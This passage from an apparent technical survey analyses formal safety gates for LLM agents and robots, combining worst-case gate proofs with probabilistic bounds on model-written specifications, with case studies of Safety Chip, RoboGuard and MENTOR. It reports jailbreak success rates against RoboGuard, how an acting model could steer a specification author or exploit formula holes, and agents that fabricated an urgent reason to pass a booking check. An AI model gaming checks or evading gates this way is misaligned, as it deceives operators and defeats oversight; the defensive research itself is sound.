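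For safety properties, randomness doesn't help in this way. A violation takes only finitely many steps. If every possible output has positive probability, then any violation the gate fails to prevent also has positive probability. A gate that enforces the property with probability one therefore enforces it against every behaviour. Assuming that the model is random instead of hostile helps only if the engineer will accept some small chance of a violation.

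### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

Accepting a small chance of failure is often reasonable, and a natural objection to worst-case guarantees is that real models aren't adversaries. A gate built for the worst imaginable model may refuse useful actions, and a specification can be unrealizable because of behaviour that no deployed model shows.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) prefer yes-or-no guarantees where they are achievable, but argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a whole system needs probabilistic ones because the model's outputs are random, sensors are noisy, and the surroundings change. They propose *probabilistic contracts*, in which a component whose assumptions are met delivers its guarantee with at least a stated probability.

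Their example is a care robot with three layers of checks. The first compares the plan with the instructions and policies before the robot observes its surroundings. The second checks whether the robot is certified for its current surroundings. The third controls movement, for instance by limiting the arm's force. If the layers hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the system is safe with probability at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2, whether or not their failures are independent. Three layers at 99% give at least 97%. The same formula applied to 1,000 steps at 99.9% gives a lower bound of zero, so contracts don't solve the problem of long runs.

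Statistical bounds also require knowing the probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that steps in a run depend on each other, that layers sharing a language model can fail together, and that a new model needs new estimates.

For short outputs, software can compute the probabilities directly. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) takes a prompt and a fixed test for acceptable responses, and builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. The total probability of finished responses that pass the test is a lower bound on the chance of an acceptable response. One minus the total for those that fail is an upper bound. Both bounds hold whenever the search stops, and neither relies on sampling or exchangeability. On a test for toxic text with Qwen3-4B, the bounds averaged 68.4% and 90.8% over 300 prompts, and a prompt took about two minutes.

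These bounds are still far from the 1 in 19,500 that a run of 1,000 steps would need. They also require access to the model's token probabilities, and they cover only responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens, sampled at temperature 1, to prompts known in advance. An agent's next prompt, however, depends on its last action and the result. A gate could avoid this dependence by always calling the model with a fresh context and one of a few fixed prompts. If the lower bound on the probability of "propose" were at least 1% for every such prompt, and each call sampled independently, that bound would establish the fixed minimum in the almost-sure argument.

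The objection that worst-case guarantees are too pessimistic is weakest where other people write what the model reads, because the chance of a bad output depends on the prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues wrapped requests for private email addresses in adversarial instructions. For each of the five models they tested, they certified with 95% confidence that at least 42% of these prompts had more than a 10% chance of making the model reveal an address from a leaked set. That figure describes randomly chosen adversarial prompts, but an attacker would use the most effective one. A worst-case claim is also well defined for a random model, although Bensalem and colleagues suggest otherwise for whole systems, because a theorem about every sequence of outputs covers any sequence the model produces.

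The worst-case treatment therefore suits rules that a gate can enforce by refusing actions, especially when a single breach, such as paying out money or releasing private data, does lasting harm. The gate will refuse some actions unnecessarily, and ordinary tests can measure how many.

When progress depends on the model, a completion rate over recorded runs, or an almost-sure argument with a defensible minimum probability, is usually more useful than a theorem that assumes the model cooperates. Statistical methods also suit the questions of whether a formula matches a person's intention and whether a label matches the world, because the worst case over all possible translations is a wrong formula, and no controller can be correct for every meaning a request might have had.

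## Systems that use models in both roles

One language model can write the specification for a gate, and a second can propose actions to that gate. The system then has a worst-case guarantee about the written specification φ̂. If the first model has been calibrated, the system also has a statistical guarantee about whether φ̂ captures the intended specification φ*. The two guarantees combine into a single bound, although each covers only its own step.

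### One bound from two guarantees

Let σ be a gate that a sound tool built for φ̂. As before, m is the sequence of the acting model's outputs and w is what the rest of the world does.

1. By the gate's proof, trace(σ, m, w) ⊨ φ̂ for every m and every w.
2. If φ̂ implies φ*, all these traces also satisfy φ*, so no model can make the system violate φ*.
3. A violation of φ* is therefore possible only if φ̂ doesn't imply φ*. Suppose this has probability at most α.

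It follows that

Pr(for some m and w, trace(σ, m, w) violates φ*) ≤ α.

This result follows from the definitions and is not a published finding about a particular system. Nobody has measured α for the complete systems described below, so we can't yet evaluate the result numerically for any of them.

The phrase "for some m" is inside the probability because only the formula is random. Once the author has written it, the gate either stops every model forever or has a hole. The bound therefore doesn't grow with the length of the run, unlike a bound on an acting model's errors. It also holds if the acting model reads the formula and searches it for holes.

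The gate does not reduce α. Suppose an author gets the door formula wrong for one corridor in twenty. In the other nineteen, no model can drive the robot through a closed door. In the twentieth, a careless model may do so now and then, and a hostile one every day. The bound limits how many corridors have a faulty gate, but not how often the robot hits the door in those corridors.

*NL2RCtrl* could supply α, but it bounds the probability of issuing a controller that can violate φ*, so the combined claim is about issuing a gate. If the pipeline abstains, the acting model has to stay switched off. The calibration also used controllers rather than gates, which are harder to build because the model's proposals are additional inputs. This doesn't weaken the bound, because if a gate can win against every stream of proposals, a controller can win the original game by generating the proposals itself.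 Leaving aside timeouts, the pipeline would therefore issue a gate only where it could also have issued a controller. It would issue fewer gates than controllers, though. For example, one sample request in the paper's prompt is to reach the blue region eventually, which a gate that can only refuse proposals can't enforce.

As with controllers, φ̂ only has to imply φ*, not be equivalent to it. In the vehicle experiment, a single translation led to a wrong controller for 34.52% of requests under the equivalence test and 22.68% under this looser test.

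The vehicle software also adds "never enter an obstacle" to every formula, and the model writes only the task. A rule that people write and check this way doesn't depend on α. The gate's guarantee for it is not probabilistic and holds however badly the model translates the task.

### What the bound takes for granted

Besides a sound tool and a correct description of the surroundings, the combined bound needs four premises.

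| Premise | How the corridor gate can fail without it |
|---|---|
| The interface is complete, so the model can affect the world only through the gate | The model moves the robot with a maintenance command |
| The labelling is correct | *Open* is true while the door is shut |
| The specification comes from the same kind of source as the calibration cases | Engineers calibrated on single sentences, and the new request is a ten-page manual |
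| The acting model has no influence on the text the author reads | The model rewords the request until the author drops a G |

The last premise is easy to overlook because the gate's own proof has no such restriction. The author must not read anything the acting model writes or selects, though the acting model may read everything the author writes. This restriction is needed because α is an average over requests. If an author gets 5% of requests wrong, independently, an acting model that could submit 20 wordings and keep one that led to a loose formula would succeed in about 64% of cases.

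Labelling can be another source of statistical error. If a model labels text incorrectly in at most a fraction β of runs, the chance that a run goes wrong because of the formula or the labels is at most α + β. But β is estimated from runs with particular acting models. A different acting model may produce text that is harder to label, so the claim no longer covers every acting model.

### The safety chip: one gate, checked and unchecked formulas

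*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that used models in both roles. GPT-4 translated English safety constraints into LTL, controlled a simulated household robot, and explained violations to the robot's planner. An automaton blocked any action that would violate the formulas. Experts then corrected the formulas, and the team repeated the tests.

| Setup | Safe runs, moving between rooms | Safe runs, handling objects |
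|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 38% | 30% |
| Constraints in the prompt | 56% | 56% |
| Gate with unchecked formulas | 84% | 94% |
| Gate with expert-checked formulas | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows differ only in who decided the final version of φ̂. Bad formulas also interfered with harmless tasks. Between rooms, the robot completed 76% of its tasks with unchecked formulas and 98% with checked ones. The method assumes perfect knowledge of which propositions are true, and the simulator supplied that knowledge.

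### RoboGuard: an author that doesn't see the user's prompt

The safety chip's constraints stay fixed while the robot moves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, in which a model writes new formulas whenever the robot's map changes. The designer supplies general rules in English, which in the main tests were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. The model that writes the formulas receives these rules, a description of the robot's commands and the current map, but not the user's prompt.

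Each proposition is a command applied to something on the map, such as *goto(region_1)*. If the map shows a person in region 1, the specification's author may write G ¬goto(region_1). Labelling a plan is easy because software can read the commands directly from it. The author now has to judge whether going to region 1 could hurt someone, which is harder.

A second model plans the robot's actions. Software checks the plan against an automaton for φ̂, the conjunction of all the author's formulas. If the plan satisfies φ̂, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard falls back on the safety specification. The theorem is that the resulting plan is safe according to φ̂, whatever plan the second model proposed.

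A formula from one of the paper's examples shows how much depends on the words "according to φ̂". The author model wanted the robot to leave a doorway immediately after entering it and wrote

G(goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1)).

The F operator allows any delay, and *goto* is a command rather than a position. If the robot drives to the doorway and then reports back to the user, it appears to satisfy the formula while still blocking the door.

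GPT-4o filled both roles in the simulations. The team wrote ten requests for each of seven kinds of harmful behaviour and tried every request in three environments, for a total of 210 trials per attack method. Some attacks used a fixed template to disguise the request, and others used a model to search for wording that worked. The last four rows of the table show searches run against RoboGuard itself, with increasing access to its workings.

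| Attack | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Search against the unprotected robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Search that sees RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| Search that also sees the map | – | 2.9% |
| Search that also sees the formulas | – | 3.8% |
| Search with full access | – | 5.2% |

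The robot completed all the safe tasks in both conditions. On a real wheeled robot, the search-based attack succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. Zero successes in 35 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%, even if the attempts were independent.

Keeping the user's prompt away from the author protects the fourth premise. An attacker can get the planner to propose anything, but the theorem already covers every proposal. The attacker can't easily get the author to write a weaker formula. That would explain why full access helped so little, since the search could look for holes in the formulas but not make new ones.

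Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to the formulas, for instance where the model writing them had to infer that a hammer can be a weapon. In their office building tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when that model reasoned step by step before writing the formulas and 12.8% when it didn't. The rate was 25.7% without that reasoning and with more random sampling. The theorem held in all three cases. These rates probably underestimate how often the formulas had holes, because an attack can miss a hole.

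The separation isn't complete, because the planner decides where the robot goes and so which parts of the map the author sees. The planner can also send a question of its choice to a vision model, and the answer can update the map. No experiment tested whether a planner could steer the author in this way. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that a badly compromised one would make it unsafe.

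A model that rewrites the formula throughout the run also has many chances to make a mistake, as a player does. In one test, the map was empty at first and the model wrote no constraints, adding one only after the robot had found a person. If each of n formulas has a hole with probability at most α, the only general bound on the chance of at least one hole is nα. At 1% per formula, this bound reaches 100% after 100 formulas and is then useless.

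### MENTOR: a shield from a company manual

In *MENTOR*, all the specification writing takes place before the agent starts. The input is a manual for human staff, and the resulting shield can be reused for every later task under that manual. The running example is a travel manual with three rules. An agent must check the distance before any booking, must not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

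Three agents, all running Claude Opus 5, write the specification:

1. A translator turns the manual into temporal formulas and constraints on the arguments of tool calls.
2. An evaluator reads the manual, invents sequences of tool calls and marks each one as allowed or forbidden.
3. Ordinary software compares these marks with the specification's verdicts and sends any disagreements to the translator.
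4. The translator revises the specification or disputes the mark. An orchestrator settles disputes that remain.

The loop stops when the verdicts agree or after a fixed number of rounds. The researchers state that agreement is some evidence, but not proof, that the specification captures every requirement. If the translator and the evaluator misread a rule in the same way, comparing their verdicts won't reveal the error.

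The formula for the first rule is

¬booked W checked.

Here p W q ("weak until") means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does. The software tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. Another formula, F booked_ok, requires a successful booking before the agent finishes.

Software turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses a tool and the environment chooses the result. At each position, it marks a tool as *unsafe* if using it would break a rule at once or make a later breach unavoidable, and as *progressing* if using it would help meet an outstanding duty. Before the distance check, both booking tools are unsafe and the distance tool is progressing. The call that ends the task is unsafe until the booking has succeeded. A separate solver checks the tool's arguments, for example whether the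 agent may ask for business class.

While the agent works, a labelling model converts text into the values the formulas use. Before the first call, it reads the customer's request and records the route and whether the customer gave an urgent reason. Later, it maps each free-text tool result to a label from a fixed list, such as "at least 500 km".

The shield can constrain the agent in two ways. The *prompt shield* refuses a bad call, quotes the rule and suggests a specific acceptable call. The *token shield* also changes the model's probabilities for its next piece of text. It sets to zero the probability of text that can only lead to an unsafe tool, and raises the probability of text that leads to a progressing one. The boost grows while the agent keeps ignoring a progressing tool. The token shield requires access to the model's probabilities, and it treats each argument separately, so software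 still checks the finished call.

The worst-case guarantee covers only the prohibitions, and only if the labels are correct. It can't cover the duties because a booking tool that always returned an error would prevent the agent from ever fulfilling the duty. The shield also eventually lets the agent end the task with duties unfulfilled, after 25 calls on the main benchmark.

#### Agents that invented an urgent reason

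When agents without a shield tried to book business class, the tool rejected the request with a message that business class required an urgent business need. The agents often then made one up. A rule that checked only whether the booking form contained a reason would have accepted the invented one.

*MENTOR* avoids the problem by taking the reason from the customer's request, which the labeller reads before the agent acts. In the one shielded run where an agent still wrote down an urgent need, the shield blocked the booking. DynaGuard, which uses a model to judge each call, blocked the invented reason in ten runs and let it through in two. *MENTOR* applies the fourth premise to labels, since the acting model can't write the text that determines whether its action is allowed.

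#### Results on eight domains

The tests covered four domains from the MANTRA benchmark, two from AgentOrca and two from SOP-Bench. The table shows the average success rate of a single run on MANTRA, without a shield and then with the prompt shield. Retail and Airline are adapted from τ²-bench.

| Agent | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% → 61% | 48% → 59% | 12% → 39% | 24% → 60% |
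| Qwen3 8B | 62% → 80% | 48% → 78% | 31% → 53% | 46% → 75% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 72% → 79% | 67% → 77% | 46% → 49% | 63% → 67% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% → 84% | 41% → 73% | 35% → 49% | 46% → 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72% → 82% | 71% → 77% | 39% → 53% | 47% → 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 78% | 71% → 80% | 29% → 41% | 67% → 67% |

The perfect scores of SafeTap and AGENT-C measured compliance with the shield's own rules. Here the benchmark's checker determines success, which comes closer to testing φ*. The remaining failures may come from unfinished tasks, wrong labels or wrong formulas, and the success rates don't separate these causes.

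On AgentOrca, the researchers report a stricter measure, the share of tasks on which all five runs succeed. With the prompt shield, Llama 3.1 rose from 0% to 76% in banking and to 85% in healthcare. Qwen3.6 rose from 82% to 90% in banking and from 87% to 92% in healthcare. The token shield helped every agent less than the prompt shield did on this benchmark. By the same measure, however, Llama did better with the token shield in all four MANTRA domains, partly because it tended to repeat blocked calls despite written advice.

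SOP-Bench has a faulty scorer that never checks the arguments of tool calls. In the benchmark's patient-intake domain, agents must look up a patient's details and then register the patient using those details. Of the unshielded Qwen3 runs that the scorer accepted, 68% had registered a patient with details that didn't match the lookup results. None of the accepted runs with the prompt shield had this error. The researchers left SOP-Bench out of their main results.

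Two further experiments changed one model at a time and are the best available evidence on how much the author and the labeller matter. Both measure the share of tasks on which all three runs succeed. With Qwen3 as the agent in Operations, this share was 64% when Claude Opus 5 wrote the specification, 68% when GPT-5.5 did, and 34% when a Claude Sonnet model or Qwen3.8 did. A poor specification may leave an agent little better off than no shield, but this is hard to judge because the paper gives two different unshielded figures for this agent, 45% and 28%, and both measure the share of tasks on which all five runs succeed.

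The choice of labeller mattered even more in the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, where the same agent's share was 80% with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and between 2% and 7% with five open-weight models that had no special training. The choice made little difference in Retail. A small Qwen model trained on GPT-4.1's labels did about as well as GPT-4.1 mini in both domains.

These eight domains are too few to supply a useful α. Even if every specification had been right, eight calibration cases would support a bound no lower than 1 in 9, or about 11%. Treating each rule as a separate case would give more data, but rules from one manual aren't independent, and a shield works only if all of them are right.

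### One model family in both positions

GPT-4 filled both roles in the safety chip, and GPT-4o filled both in RoboGuard. When both roles use the same model family, the two models may misread a rule in the same way, and the same text may mislead both. Neither study tested whether two unrelated models would have been safer.

Shared misreadings let more forbidden actions through than independent ones do, although the combined bound holds either way because it doesn't depend on independence. Suppose the author and the player, each working alone, would misread a rule in 10% of manuals. If their mistakes are independent, both models are wrong in 1% of manuals. If their mistakes are identical, both are wrong in 10%, and the player proposes exactly the forbidden action that the gate fails to block. Both rates are within α = 10%. A shared misreading is also hard to notice, because the log shows a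 compliant agent and no refusals.

Measurements suggest that different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between people. Changing the provider may therefore help less than hoped. However, both studies tested answers to questions, so applying their results to a specification author and a player is an inference.

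Changing the notation may help more than changing the provider. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrote 30 specifications for one small programming task. The most common version appeared eight times and was wrong, while the correct one appeared five times, so a majority vote would pick the wrong version. Joining the versions with "and", as *NL2RCtrl* does, would keep the correct requirement if it was among the versions joined.

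Dai and colleagues instead had the model write each specification in two artificial languages, designed to express the same meaning with differently structured formulas. They accepted a specification only if a solver proved the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best alternative, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of tasks and 42.9% on another. The specifications were in first-order logic, and nobody has yet tried the method on temporal formulas for a gate.

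The second concern has more direct evidence when the model writes the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a written requirement and a C program that didn't meet it, without telling them the program was faulty. A faithful specification should fail verification against such a program. Of the 1,730 well-formed specifications, 185 passed. The researchers classed 111 of these as following the program's mistake and the other 74 as too weak to detect it. Their classification relied on test runs and agreed only moderately with human judgment. The study also had no comparison group of models that saw only the requirement for the faulty programs.

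Having the models first work out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone barely helped, raising the number of correct specifications from 676 to 680. This may be because the models still saw the faulty program before writing the final version. The result suggests that the author of a specification must be kept completely separate from whatever the specification constrains. *claimcheck* (2026) applies the same separation to checking specifications. One model restates a specification in English without seeing the requirement, and a second compares the restatement with the requirement. The stated reason is that a model that has just read the requirement tends to agree that the specification matches it.

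The program in that experiment corresponds to the acting model's output, so the fourth premise matters in practice as well as in the proof. The premise can also fail gradually. If engineers ask the author to relax a rule whenever the gate refuses too many calls, an agent that keeps proposing forbidden calls influences the next version of the formula.

Text from outside can also reach both models, for example through a manual or a map. One misleading sentence could then weaken the formula and lead the player to the gap this leaves. The combined bound does not cover this case, because the specification is unlike the calibration cases. Two models from one family seem more likely to be misled by the same sentence, but none of these studies measured that.

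The closest thing to a test for shared misreadings comes from *MENTOR*, though it wasn't designed as one. Claude Opus 5 wrote the specifications, and the agents included Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same family, and GPT-5.4 mini, from another. In three of the four domains, the shield raised Haiku's single-run success rate by less than GPT-5.4 mini's. Shared misreadings would produce this pattern, but so would Haiku's higher starting point in two of those three domains or a difference in how well the agents follow advice. The standard errors, five to seven percentage points, are also as large as some of the gaps. A proper test would pair authors and players from several families under the same manuals and count the violations of φ* that each gate let through.
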